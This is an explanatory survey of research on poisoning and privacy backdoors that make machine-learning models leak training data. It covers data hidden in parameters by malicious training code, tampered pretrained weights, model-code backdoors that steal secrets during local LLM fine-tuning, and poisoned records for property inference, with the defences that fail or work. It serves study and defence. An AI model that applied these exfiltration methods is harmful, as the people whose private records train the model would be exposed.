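# Poisoning and privacy backdoors that amplify training-data leakage

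## How trained models leak data and where an attacker can interfere

A machine-learning model retains traces of its training data, and people with access to the model can sometimes recover them. Most research on this leakage studies models trained in good faith, but since 2017 a smaller line of work has studied attackers who deliberately make the leakage worse. An attacker can add records to the training set, which is a form of data poisoning. An attacker can also publish a pretrained model with weights altered to leak more of the data someone later trains it on, which researchers call a privacy backdoor, or supply the training code. The victim in each case is the party whose private data goes into the model.

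### Training, loss and fine-tuning

A model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. Training is the search for good values. Take a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories and gives each category a probability. The training program feeds it examples that already carry the right answer and measures the error with a loss function, most often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right category. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1; a probability of 0.01 yields 4.6. The program then nudges every weight in whichever direction reduces the loss:

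new θ = θ − η × Σ ∇ℓ(f(x), y)

Here θ is the model's weights, f(x) is its output on input x, y is the right answer and ℓ is the loss. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η is a small step size called the learning rate, and the sum runs over a small batch of examples. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step with fresh batches, often many thousands of times.

Leakage starts because each step lowers the loss on the particular records in the batch. After enough steps, the model usually does better on its training records than on new ones of the same kind, a gap called overfitting. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, point out that standard neural networks can memorize whole datasets with random labels, which they can only do by storing the individual records because there is no pattern to learn.

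Many organisations now download a base model that someone else has trained on a huge general dataset, then train it further, or fine-tune it, on a small dataset of their own. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) explains that this costs less than training from scratch and often gives a more accurate result. When that paper was written, the public hub Hugging Face hosted over 500,000 models, and anyone with a registered account could add another. Fine-tuning data is often sensitive. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a hospital's doctor–patient chats and a company's customer-service data. An organisation may therefore use private records to fine-tune a model whose origin it knows very little about.

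### Four kinds of leak

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. If a hospital trains a model on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a certain patient's record was in the set also learns that patient's diagnosis (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*).

Attribute inference fills in a missing feature of a partly known record. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who knows some of a person's survey answers and queries a model trained on that survey to infer a more sensitive one. The success of such attacks is easy to overstate because population statistics often suffice for a good guess. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attacks with such guesses by trying to identify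 Hispanic patients in Texas hospital data. An attacker who already held 5,000 similar records was correct for 62 of the 100 most likely candidates without access to the model, and for 64 with full access. With only 50 similar records, the figures were 24 and 50. The model did leak information to the attacker with 50 records, but this was mostly information about the population, which also puts people outside the training set at risk.

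Property inference attacks try to learn an aggregate fact about the training data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on conversations between patients and doctors, then estimated the share of female patients. In one simple method, they prompted the model with an opening line such as a patient's greeting, had it generate many conversations, and counted how many of the invented patients were women. This exposes no individual, but a hospital may well consider its patient mix, or the share of its patients with HIV, confidential.

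Data extraction recovers the content of training records. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got two commercial models to reproduce more than 70% of a *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word by simply asking them to continue the text. Most of their attempts on other books recovered far less. Models can memorize private data, such as card numbers and addresses, in the same way. To measure this risk safely, researchers plant canaries, which are made-up secrets such as a random six-digit number, and check where the true value ranks among the attacker's guesses. The usual score is exposure, log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value). A six-digit canary has an exposure of about 10 bits if it ranks 1,000th out of a million possible values, and about 20 bits if it ranks first.

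### Telling two worlds apart

Membership inference gets most of the attention, partly because it is the simplest leak to measure and partly because extraction attacks use it as a component. Researchers define it as a game in which a coin toss decides whether the victim trains the model with or without a given record. The attacker then examines the trained model and has to say whether the record was included.

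Attackers differ in how closely they can examine a model. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only a final answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data. Papers on privacy backdoors generally use the narrower sense.

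Early work scored attacks by accuracy, the share of right guesses when half the records are members. Shokri and colleagues reported a median of 94% against models they had trained on retail data with Google's service. Carlini and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose a dataset covers 100,000 users. Attack A is always right about a known group of 100 and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, even though Attack A reveals for certain whether each of 100 people is a member and Attack B reveals almost nothing about anyone.

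Real attacks have the same problem. The crudest one classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is low. When Carlini and colleagues ran it on an image classifier, it was 60% accurate overall but only 48% accurate among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable.

Most papers therefore now report both the true-positive rate, which is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that it flags. Researchers fix the false-positive rate at a low level, commonly 0.1% or 1%, and measure how many members the attack still finds. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% lets the attack flag one non-member. At that rate, an attack with an 8% true-positive rate flags 80 members, while the low-loss attack flags none.

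Even this measure overstates an attacker's success when members are rare. If the same 1,000 members are mixed with 99,000 other people, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 99 wrong accusations alongside 80 right ones. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found that the share of correct accusations often fell well below the near-perfect levels of earlier tests when members made up 10% of the population or less and the attacker had to set the decision threshold without the victim's own data. Carlini and colleagues had preferred the true-positive and false-positive rates because they do not depend on how common members are, which an outsider often cannot know. Both points are right, but even when the true-positive rate is high, judging whether a single accusation is likely to be correct requires an estimate of how common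 members are.

### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio test

The low-loss attack fails because records differ in difficulty. A model may have a high loss on a strange photograph that it trained on and a low loss on an ordinary one that it did not. The attacker needs to know what loss to expect for a given record both when the model has trained on it and when it has not.

Shadow models supply that knowledge. Shokri and colleagues introduced them: the attacker trains imitations of the victim's model on similar data, and so knows exactly which records went into each one. Carlini and colleagues built their likelihood-ratio attack, usually called LiRA, on the same idea. It works like this:

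1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the target record and half without.
2. For each one, the attacker notes the probability p that it gives to the record's right answer and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Raw losses do not follow a bell curve. The converted values roughly do.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that did not.
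4. The attacker queries the victim's model, converts its answer in the same way, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

A large ratio suggests membership. In an invented example, the "with" curve is centred on 4 and the "without" curve on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the victim's model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, φ is about 3.9, a value about 65 times more likely if the victim trained on the record than if they didn't.

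With 256 shadow models, the attack found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The original shadow-model method found 0.3%. The difference looks much smaller when measured by accuracy, which was 63.8% for the attack and 59.6% for the original method.

In later tests, Jebreel and Sánchez found the method much weaker against models whose makers had taken ordinary steps against overfitting, and weaker still when they had started from a pretrained model. At the strictest settings, it also flagged rather different records from one run to the next. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled the method up to language models with as many as a billion parameters. It could succeed, but in practical settings its AUC stayed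 below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is pure guessing. An attacker who waits for an honestly trained model may therefore learn rather little, which is a reason to interfere beforehand. Tramèr and colleagues add this interference to the game by letting the attacker change something before training starts, with the aim of making the two worlds easier to tell apart.

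### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how far apart the two worlds can get. A randomized training process M satisfies it, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any outcome; δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If S is the set of results that lead a membership-inference attacker to answer "member", the inequality becomes: true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the right-hand side exceeds 100%, so the inequality sets no limit at that false-positive rate. Large values of ε are still common because the noise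 that protects records also reduces accuracy; NIST cites ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US census release. The standard training method, DP-SGD, limits each example's gradient and adds noise.

Tramèr and colleagues note that the differential privacy guarantee holds for any dataset, including one that an attacker has poisoned. But the guarantee covers only individual records. A fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of women in it, barely changes when one record does. NIST reports negative results from attempts to use differential privacy against property inference, which aims to learn such facts.

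### Changing what a model leaks

Most research on poisoning studies attacks that change a model's behavior. NIST divides these into integrity attacks, which make the model give answers that suit the attacker, and availability attacks, which stop it from being useful. Spammers have sent millions of emails to try to mis-train Gmail's spam filter. A backdoor changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a hidden trigger. BadNets (2017) was the first backdoor attack to use poisoning. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and relabels them, and the trained classifier then misclassifies any image that carries the patch.

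Attacks on privacy use these tools for a different purpose, to make a model's answers or weights reveal information about other people's records. The model can still give good answers, since the attacker wants the victim to deploy it. Accuracy on held-out data, which nearly everyone checks, is therefore a poor way to detect these attacks. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) produced leaking models with virtually the same accuracy as normal ones.

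### Records, weights or code

Tramèr and colleagues consider it a weak assumption that an attacker can add a few records once, because the attacker has no other part in the training. Wen and colleagues disagree, arguing that developers usually fine-tune on carefully curated data and that a curator would probably spot and remove mislabelled examples. The assumption is more realistic for a company that pools data with partners or collects it from the public, since strangers can contribute, than for a hospital that trains on its own files, where they mostly cannot.

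An attacker who tampers with weights bypasses the curator, since they never touch the private data. They alter the base model once, upload it, and then cannot control how the victim fine-tunes it. The access they need afterwards depends on their goal. Wen and colleagues strengthen membership inference using only queries to the fine-tuned model. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) presents attacks that aim to recover whole fine-tuning examples, and the most powerful of these require access to the fine-tuned weights. This restricts the attacker when the victim keeps the model behind an interface instead of publishing it.

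Malicious training code has the widest reach because it has direct access to the private data. Song and colleagues assume that the victim has isolated the computer, so the code cannot send anything out and the attacker sees neither the data nor the training run. Only the finished model leaves the computer, so the code hides the data in the model.

| Where the attacker interferes | What the attacker needs beforehand | Access needed afterwards |
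|---|---|---|
| Training records (Tramèr and colleagues) | A chance to add records; knowledge of the type of data, the training method and, for a targeted attack, the record or its possible values | Queries |
| Weights, to strengthen membership inference (Wen and colleagues) | A set of candidate records and some similar data | Queries that return confidence scores |
| Weights, to recover fine-tuning examples (Feng and Tramèr) | A rough idea of how the victim's inputs are distributed | The weights; queries are enough for membership inference, and for extraction from simple models |
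| Training code (Song and colleagues) | For images, no knowledge of the data; for text, a vocabulary, which public text can supply | The weights or queries, depending on the method |

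## Training code that hides data in a model's parameters, from 2017

In 2017, the standard precaution against untrusted training code was to isolate it. Algorithmia, a marketplace where developers sold training programs, told customers worried about leaks to use only programs without internet access. Academics had proposed cloud services in which a secret training algorithm could output only a trained model. Song and colleagues asked how much private data could still leak through the model.

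In their scenario, an attacker supplies the training code, and only the finished model leaves the sealed environment. The data holder checks the model for accuracy on held-out data and for overfitting. If it passes, the holder publishes its weights or lets customers query it. In these experiments, the attacker changed only the steps around the core training algorithm, such as preparing the data or processing the finished weights.

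### Four ways to store data in a model

The simplest method trains the model normally and then alters its parameters. Each parameter was a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits. The last digits have almost no effect on predictions, so the malicious code overwrites them with some of the training data, compressed and encrypted. Anyone who has the parameters and the key can read the data back without error.

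The capacity is the number of parameters times the number of spare bits. One of the models sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics and had 2.6 million parameters. Using 22 bits of each gives

2.6 million × 22 = 57.2 million bits

The 11,000 training posts took up 176 million bits. Compression shrank them enough for 70% of the collection to fit in the model's parameters, and the model's accuracy went from 80.58% to 80.60%. Image models had much less room for their data. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had 460,000 parameters with 18 spare bits each. That gave 8.3 million bits for a dataset of 1,228 million, or under 1% before compression. The 70% figure therefore depends heavily on the type of model, a simple word-counting classifier with one parameter for each word-topic pair.

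Another method works during training. Developers often add a penalty to the loss, called a regularizer, to keep a model simple and discourage overfitting. The attacker's version rewards parameters for resembling the secret:

penalty = −λ × |corr(θ, s)|

Here s is a list of secret values, such as the brightness of every pixel in some training photographs. The term corr is the ordinary correlation between that list and the parameters θ, and λ sets how strongly training favours this correlation. When the correlation is high, the parameters are roughly a stretched and shifted copy of the pixels. The attacker rescales them to run from 0 to 255 and gets a blurry picture, or its negative if the correlation is below zero.

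Parameter signs give a cleaner copy but hold less. The attacker writes the secret as a string of +1s and −1s and adds a different penalty:

penalty = (λ / ℓ) × Σ max(0, −θᵢ × sᵢ)

A parameter whose sign matches its secret bit adds nothing to the sum. A mismatched parameter adds its absolute value, so training pushes it towards zero and then to the matching sign. A model with ℓ parameters can hold ℓ bits, so a pixel with 256 shades takes up eight parameters instead of one. Errors damage text more, because each word needs 17 bits and a single wrong bit produces a different word. Film reviews recovered this way were readable but contained stray words such as "tiburon" and "hippo".

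These methods don't work for an attacker who can only query the model. Instead, the malicious code adds invented inputs to the training set and gives them labels that encode the secret. A label with c possible values can carry ⌊log₂ c⌋ bits, so a two-category model yields one bit per query. The inputs are meaningless, such as a black image with one lit pixel, and no pattern predicts their labels, so the model has to memorize them. The code generates these images with a fixed procedure. The attacker later uses the same procedure to recreate the images, submits them to the model and reads the secret from the labels it returns.

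Song and colleagues tried this on a model that classified 50 × 50 pixel photographs of faces as male or female. The model gave only one-bit answers, so storing every pixel with four bits took 10,000 invented inputs per face. With 170,000 invented inputs, three times the number of real photographs, the researchers recovered 17 faces.

The table compares the four methods on this classifier, which had 57,000 training photographs, 460,000 parameters and a normal accuracy of 97.4%. The pixel error is the average difference in brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.

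| Method | Access needed | Greyscale faces stored | Pixel error | Change in accuracy (points) | Trace in the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Weights | Room for about 460, uncompressed | 0 | −0.11 | Confined to the low bits |
| Correlation | Weights | About 200 | 15.0 | −0.16 | Clearly abnormal distribution |
| Signs | Weights | 25 | 0.15 | +0.01 | Values bunched near zero |
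| Invented inputs | Queries | 17 | 11.4 | −0.50 | None visible |

Accuracy fell more on a harder task, identifying which of 530 people a face belonged to. The sign method lowered it by 2.6 percentage points and the invented inputs by up to 3.7.

The parameters of an honestly trained model form a bell curve around zero. The correlation method distorts that curve badly. The sign method narrows it, but a common legitimate regularizer has a similar effect. Adding invented inputs leaves no visible mark because the training is normal and only the dataset is larger. To spot abnormal parameters, the data holder must know what such a model's parameters usually look like, and someone who had to borrow the training code may well not know. Data hidden in the low-order bits is easier to remove, since the holder can overwrite those bits with random noise without losing accuracy.

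### One bit per person

The query channel had yielded only 17 faces out of 57,000. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, got much more out of the same channel by leaking only whether each record was in the training set. That is a single bit, which one invented input can carry, whereas even a rough copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph takes nearly 2,000 inputs.

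Their code computes a fingerprint of each training record, uses it to generate an image of random noise, and trains the model on both the record and the image. To test whether a particular record was in the training set, an attacker computes the same fingerprint, recreates the noise image and checks whether the model has memorized it. The first version identified only 52% of training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and it reduced the model's accuracy. Many image models rescale their inputs using averages over each batch, and mixing noise with photographs distorted those averages. When the researchers rescaled the noise images separately, the attack identified an average of 99.99% of training records across five image datasets, compared with 13% for a standard attack on honestly trained models. Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

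Privacy audits can also miss this kind of leak. Before releasing a new model, a data holder might test it with a standard membership-inference attack. That attack queries the model with the records themselves, and on those queries the tampered models looked about as private as untampered ones. The leak appears only when the model is queried with particular noise images, which the auditor does not know how to make. A good audit score is therefore weak evidence that a model trained with someone else's code is private.

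### Retrieving stored records by number

In *Transpose Attack*, Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) stole whole training images by training networks to do one job forwards and another backwards. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a grid of weights. If the attacker flips each grid along its diagonal and reverses the order of the layers, the same weights form a second network that starts from the original's output end. The malicious code alternates between teaching the forward network to classify images and teaching the backward network to turn an index number into a particular training image. The model works as a classifier when tested in the usual way, but the attacker can run it in reverse to retrieve the images one by one.

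A small network stored all 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A larger one stored about 21,000 photographs of 800 celebrities at good quality. A new model trained on the stolen photographs scored 64.3% at recognising facial attributes, against 65.6% for one trained on the originals. Capacity depends on how much the images have in common. The networks stored only about 5,000 recognisable pictures from CIFAR-10, where subjects and backgrounds vary more.

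An attacker needs a network's weights to run it backwards. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works without them. A classifier with 100 categories normally returns 100 scores. The tampered training code trains it to respond to certain artificial patterns with 100 pixel values instead, which make up a 10 × 10 patch of a training image. The pattern specifies the image, the patch and the colour channel. The attacker needs 27 queries for each small photograph and pieces the patches together. Patterns outside the stored range return only noise, which shows the attacker where the collection ends and gives some assurance that the images are real.

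Luzon and colleagues' attack extracted 5,000 photographs from one classifier, far more than the 17 faces Song and colleagues extracted in 2017. Much of the difference arises because Luzon and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees all the raw scores, while Song and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the winning label. The attack also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 71.4% to 62.2%, and a data holder who knew roughly what accuracy to expect might reject such a model. A model that outlined tumours in brain scans was more vulnerable. Its normal output is already the size of an image, and it stored its entire training set of about 3,000 scans with a 4.2% loss in performance.

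Luzon and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 783 million parameters and trained it to reproduce a training example when the prompt contained a fixed phrase and the example's identifying code. In a test with 10,000 programming exercises, GPT-4o judged 96% of the reproduced programs equivalent to the originals. In a test with 5,000 general instructions and answers, only 27% of the reproduced texts were nearly identical in meaning to the originals, and 37% met a much looser standard. The researchers count both experiments as successes, which seems generous for the second dataset.

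They also propose a defence, a simple check on the randomness of inputs and outputs. It caught the image attacks almost every time because the trigger patterns don't look like photographs and the image patches don't look like category scores. They expect later versions of the attack to use less conspicuous triggers.

### Cleaning a model before it leaves

Some hospitals and research institutions run shared platforms, often called data lakes, where outside scientists can train models on patient scans remotely but can take away only the finished model. Song and colleagues had imagined a similar arrangement. Li, Ayache and Delingette warned in *Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (2022) that an exported network could carry scans out with it. In *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025), they used a neural network to compress abdominal CT scans into files 67 times smaller than ordinary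 lossless compression produces, and hid the files in the lower 16 bits of each parameter. The restored scans were hard to tell from the originals.

A platform operator can add a little random noise to every model before it leaves the platform. Amit and colleagues hid 1,024 photographs in one model by several methods, and found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.00000001 destroyed the copies in the low-order bits without affecting accuracy. The same noise had little effect on the copies in a transposed network, where the images are part of what the weights have learned. Removing those copies took so much noise that it also badly degraded the classifier. Attackers who use low-order bits can also adapt by using a bulkier form of compressed scan, described in the 2025 study on CT scans, that survives noise but fits fewer scans into the model.

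The operator can also train the model a little further before releasing it, to overwrite any hidden data. In Amit and colleagues' tests, this worked against only one of three network types. Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, got better results by using a different learning rate for each layer. On three medical image datasets, their method disrupted the leading attacks, kept the model accurate and left the stolen images useless for training. The operator has to use its own code for this step, because otherwise the attacker would control it too.

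### Stealing keys during local fine-tuning

The attacks above work only if the victim runs someone else's training program. Organisations that fine-tune language models usually write their own training scripts, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that this does not solve the problem. A downloaded model often comes with code that defines how its layers compute, and this code runs at every training step. Nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require the user to run such code.

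The attacker in this study publishes a model with tampered code. The victim downloads it, fine-tunes it on an offline computer using their own scripts, data preparation and software libraries, and then offers it as an online service. The attacker sees only the text the model generates, not its weights or output probabilities.

The targets are passwords, access keys, phone numbers, card numbers and similar strings. These are hard to steal because they are close to random, so a model can't predict them from context, and each may appear only once in a large dataset. The attacker also doesn't know them in advance. The tampered code searches for strings with the typical format of a secret as the training text passes through the model. It assigns each one a number and trains the model to output the secret when given that number. It repeats this training many times. Without repetition, exact recovery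 in one test fell from 99.75% to zero. Each stored answer also contains a short check value computed from the secret, which lets the attacker distinguish real secrets from ones the model has made up.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and three tasks: writing code, answering medical questions and summarising emails. They planted about 170 to 850 artificial secrets in each dataset because real ones have mostly been removed from public datasets. The secrets made up 0.37% of the text, which matches the share of private data the researchers found in a collection of business emails. The attacker recovered 98.4% to 100% of the secrets verbatim, and performance on the tasks fell by 1.0% to 2.9%. Three larger models gave similar results. For comparison, the researchers also ran an attack that alters only a model's weights and relies on a familiar opening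 phrase to prompt each leak, and it recovered none of the secrets.

The researchers also tested the search step on real emails from the energy company Enron, where it found about 99% of the sensitive strings. That test did not cover whether a model would then memorize them.

The attack has limited capacity. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, recovery fell to 67% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 85% for the 8-billion-parameter model. At 0.82%, recovery was 17% and 47%. Larger models thus have more capacity for secrets, but too many secrets can exceed the capacity of even the 8-billion-parameter model.

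Most of the defences in the study failed:

- A safety filter on the model's answers let 23% of the stolen secrets through in plain form, and 94% once the researchers had encoded them.
- A filter that removes out-of-place words from queries left the success rate at 99.9%.
- An automated search for the attacker's trigger found nothing.
- DP-SGD with ε = 4 reduced recovery to zero. It also wiped out more than half of the improvement that fine-tuning had brought.

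DP-SGD was successful, but the malicious code runs inside the victim's training process, and Li and colleagues point out that the code could detect the protection and turn it off. Differential privacy's guarantee holds only if the program that adds the noise does so correctly.

Some simpler measures look more useful. The attacker needs at least one query per secret, or about 880 for the 850 secrets in the email dataset, so limiting queries would slow the theft and monitoring for repetitive ones would help reveal it. Removing keys and card numbers from the data before training leaves less to steal. The most direct defence is not to run model code from unknown sources.

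### Why an offline computer is not enough

"Local training is not a trust boundary," Li and colleagues write. People who train models on their own machines usually assume that this keeps their data from leaking, but in these experiments the data left inside the model, which was trained in order to be released. Isolating the computer from the network does not prevent this.

Malicious code of any kind can steal files from a connected computer by sending them elsewhere. Isolating the computer is supposed to make untrusted code safe to run, and for most kinds of software it largely does. It protects less well against malicious training code, which can hide data in the trained model, a large file of numbers that nobody can read and that the owner intends to share or build a service on.

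Song and colleagues advised data holders to demand to see the training code, but warned that inspection might miss changes that closely resemble standard techniques. In a survey cited by Chen and Pattabiraman, more than 64% of participants, on average, admitted to using outside code without inspecting it.

The argument depends on the attacker getting some access to the finished model. If a hospital trains a model on its own records and lets only its own staff use it, an outsider has nothing to decode. If the hospital opens the model to public queries, the 2026 attack becomes possible, as do the others that work through queries, such as the 2017 attack that uses invented inputs. If it publishes the weights, the remaining attacks become possible too. The experiments, which used public datasets and planted secrets, show what attackers could do under these conditions, but not how often anyone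 has tried it on a real victim.

Song and colleagues wanted training software to follow a "principle of least privilege", under which a model would retain only what its task requires. They left open how to define that requirement or check that a model meets it.

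## Poisoned records that reveal statistics of a training set, from 2021

An attacker who can only contribute training records has far less control than one who supplies the training code. Until 2021, research on such attackers dealt mainly with damage to a model's predictions. In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) appear to have been the first to use poisoned records to make a model leak information about its training data instead. Their attack is a form of property inference because it seeks aggregate facts about the other people's data.

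### Why an average can be a secret

A company that trains a spam filter on its internal emails and shares it might accept that the filter will reveal which words suggest spam. It would be much less happy if the filter also revealed the general mood of its emails, because a sour mood near the end of a financial quarter could mean that results are below expectations. If several small companies pool their emails to train one filter, a company that adds doctored emails could learn how its competitors' staff are feeling. Chase and colleagues point out that cryptographic methods that let companies train together without seeing each other's data don't prevent this, because they can't check that the data each company enters is genuine.

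*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk because it reveals nothing specific to any one person. That is mostly right about personal privacy, but in the email example the harmed party is a company. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats such aggregate statistics as trade secrets, which seems to fit that example better.

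Suri and Evans point out in *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* that these attacks are hard to distinguish from the purpose of machine learning, which is to capture the statistics of a distribution. A model that predicts income has to learn how income varies with education. It has no obvious need to record how many women were in the training set, but the two kinds of fact are hard to separate, which makes the leak hard to define and stop.

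### Guessing between two shares

To measure success, researchers reduce the problem to a guess between two possible values, t₀ and t₁, for the share of honest records that have some property:

1. A coin toss decides whether the share is t₀ or t₁, and the victim draws honest records to match.
2. The attacker, who can't see those records, adds poisoned ones until they make up a fraction p of the training set.
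3. The victim trains a model on everything.
4. The attacker queries the model and sees only the predicted labels, with no confidence scores.
5. The attacker guesses which share was the true one. Blind guessing is right half the time.

The attacker knows the training method and can obtain similar records with and without the property. This is easy when the property is an email's mood, since anyone can collect cheerful and gloomy emails. The attacker also knows in advance the two candidate values for the share of training records with the property. This is a stronger assumption, and later work relaxed it.

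### How the poison works

The theory starts from a Bayes-optimal classifier, which is as accurate as any classifier can be. It predicts the more common label for each kind of input. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and the attacker submits records that all have the property and the label 1.

Let t be the honest share of records with the property, and q the fraction of those that honestly carry the label 1. In the full training set, honest records with the property make up (1 − p)t, and (1 − p)tq of the total has both the property and the label 1. The poison adds p to each of these amounts. Among records with the property, the share labelled 1 is therefore

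((1 − p)tq + p) / ((1 − p)t + p)

Without poison, this share is q whatever the value of t, so the predicted label reveals nothing about t. Suppose instead that 10% of the data is poison and q is 0.3. If 10% of honest records have the property, the share is (0.027 + 0.1) / (0.09 + 0.1) = 0.67, and the classifier predicts 1. If 40% have it, the share is (0.108 + 0.1) / (0.36 + 0.1) = 0.45, and the classifier predicts 0. The predictions differ because the same amount of poison has a larger effect on the share when fewer honest records have the property. The attacker can therefore distinguish the two cases with a single query.

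The prediction flips where the share equals one half, which happens at

t = p / ((1 − p)(1 − 2q))

or about 0.28 in this example. Real records with the property differ from each other, and each kind has its own q, so the attacker can move the turning point by querying different records. To tell a share of 30% from one of 70% with 10% poison, the useful records are those with q between about 0.31 and 0.42. Below that range the poison flips the prediction in neither case, and above it the model predicts 1 in both.

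Chase and colleagues prove that the attack works under two conditions. First, the learning algorithm must come within a small error ε of the Bayes-optimal classifier on both the poisoned mixture and honest data. Second, records in the useful range must make up more than 2ε/τ of the honest distribution, where τ is the margin separating them from the turning point. If the algorithm meets the first condition with probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

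The leak gets worse as the model learns better, because this attack needs a model that generalises well. Membership inference, by contrast, usually benefits from overfitting. The experiments fit the theory. With 1,000 training records, the attack was 100% accurate against a network with one tiny hidden layer and 81% accurate against one with five. With 10,000 training records, accuracy against the five-layer network rose to 92%, though the attacker also trained more shadow models in that test.

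### Census records and Enron emails

A real attacker doesn't know q for each record, so Chase and colleagues estimate it by training many models on the attacker's own data. For queries, they keep the records on which those models disagree. The attacker then trains shadow models on data that includes the poison, half of them at each of the two candidate shares, and fits a linear classifier to predict the share from the labels the shadow models return.

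One set of experiments used US census surveys from 1994 and 1995, with a model that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. For comparison, the researchers ran a 2018 attack that uses no poison but reads every weight of the model. The figures are percentages of correct guesses.

| Fact about the census training set | 2018 attack, reading the weights | Labels only, no poison | Labels only, 3–5% poison | Labels only, 10% poison |
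|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women: 40% or 60% | 96 | 61 | 99 | 100 |
| Black people: 10% or 25% | 95 | 55 | 97 | 98 |
| A random added feature: 5% or 15% | 52 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the researchers gave each record a random yes-or-no value unrelated to income or anything else. Such a value doesn't help a model trained without poison make predictions, and the 2018 attack did barely better than random guessing even with access to all the weights. The poison creates a link between the random value and the label, and the strength of that link depends on how common the value was among the unpoisoned records. A data holder therefore can't rule out a leak by checking that a fact is irrelevant to the model's task.

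The other experiments used a spam filter trained on emails from Enron. The attacker had to tell whether 5% or 10% of the emails had a negative tone, which was not a column in the data but which a sentiment-analysis program could compute from the words. With 9–10% poison, the attack's accuracy exceeded 90% for every property in both datasets. More poison doesn't always help, because a model trained only on poison contains no information about anyone else's records. In the sentiment test, accuracy began to fall beyond a certain poisoning rate, and for a random feature in the emails it began to fall at a rate of about 30%.

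The poisoned models predicted the label 1 somewhat more often, so precision tended to fall and recall to rise. Chase and colleagues considered only whether people who query the model could detect the poison, and they concede that someone who inspects the training data might find it. Ten per cent is also a lot of poison to supply. One of ten equal partners would normally contribute that much data, but a stranger adding records to a big public dataset would struggle to do so.

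### Confidence scores cut the cost

*SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) needed much less poison and far fewer shadow models. The main version of its attack also uses the model's confidence scores. These can shift with much less poison than it takes to change a predicted label, because the label changes only when a probability crosses one half.

The attacker picks a group, such as women who work in sales, and finds the label that most of its members have. The poison consists of group members with that majority label switched to the other one. Let r be the number of poisoned records for every honest group member with the majority label. If the model's probabilities match the training data, then for those members its odds on the switched label become

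poisoned odds = r + (1 + r) × honest odds

where r = p / ((1 − p)tπ) and π is the fraction of the group with the majority label. The smaller the group, the larger r is for a given amount of poison.

In an invented example, π is 0.9, the honest model gives the switched label a probability of 5%, and 0.4% of the data is poison. That probability rises to 34% if the group makes up 1% of honest records, but only to 16% if it makes up 3.5%. The predicted label is the same in both cases, so an attacker can tell them apart only from the confidence scores.

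Poison also pushes the scores of different group members closer together, because a large r outweighs the differences between them. This is the main reason SNAP needs so few shadow models. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack on membership, gets one useful score from each shadow model, for the one record it targets. SNAP gets a score for every group member it queries, so four shadow models per candidate share are enough to fit a bell curve to the log-odds. The attacker sets a threshold between the two curves, queries the victim's model on up to 1,000 group members, and picks the share that most of their scores favor.

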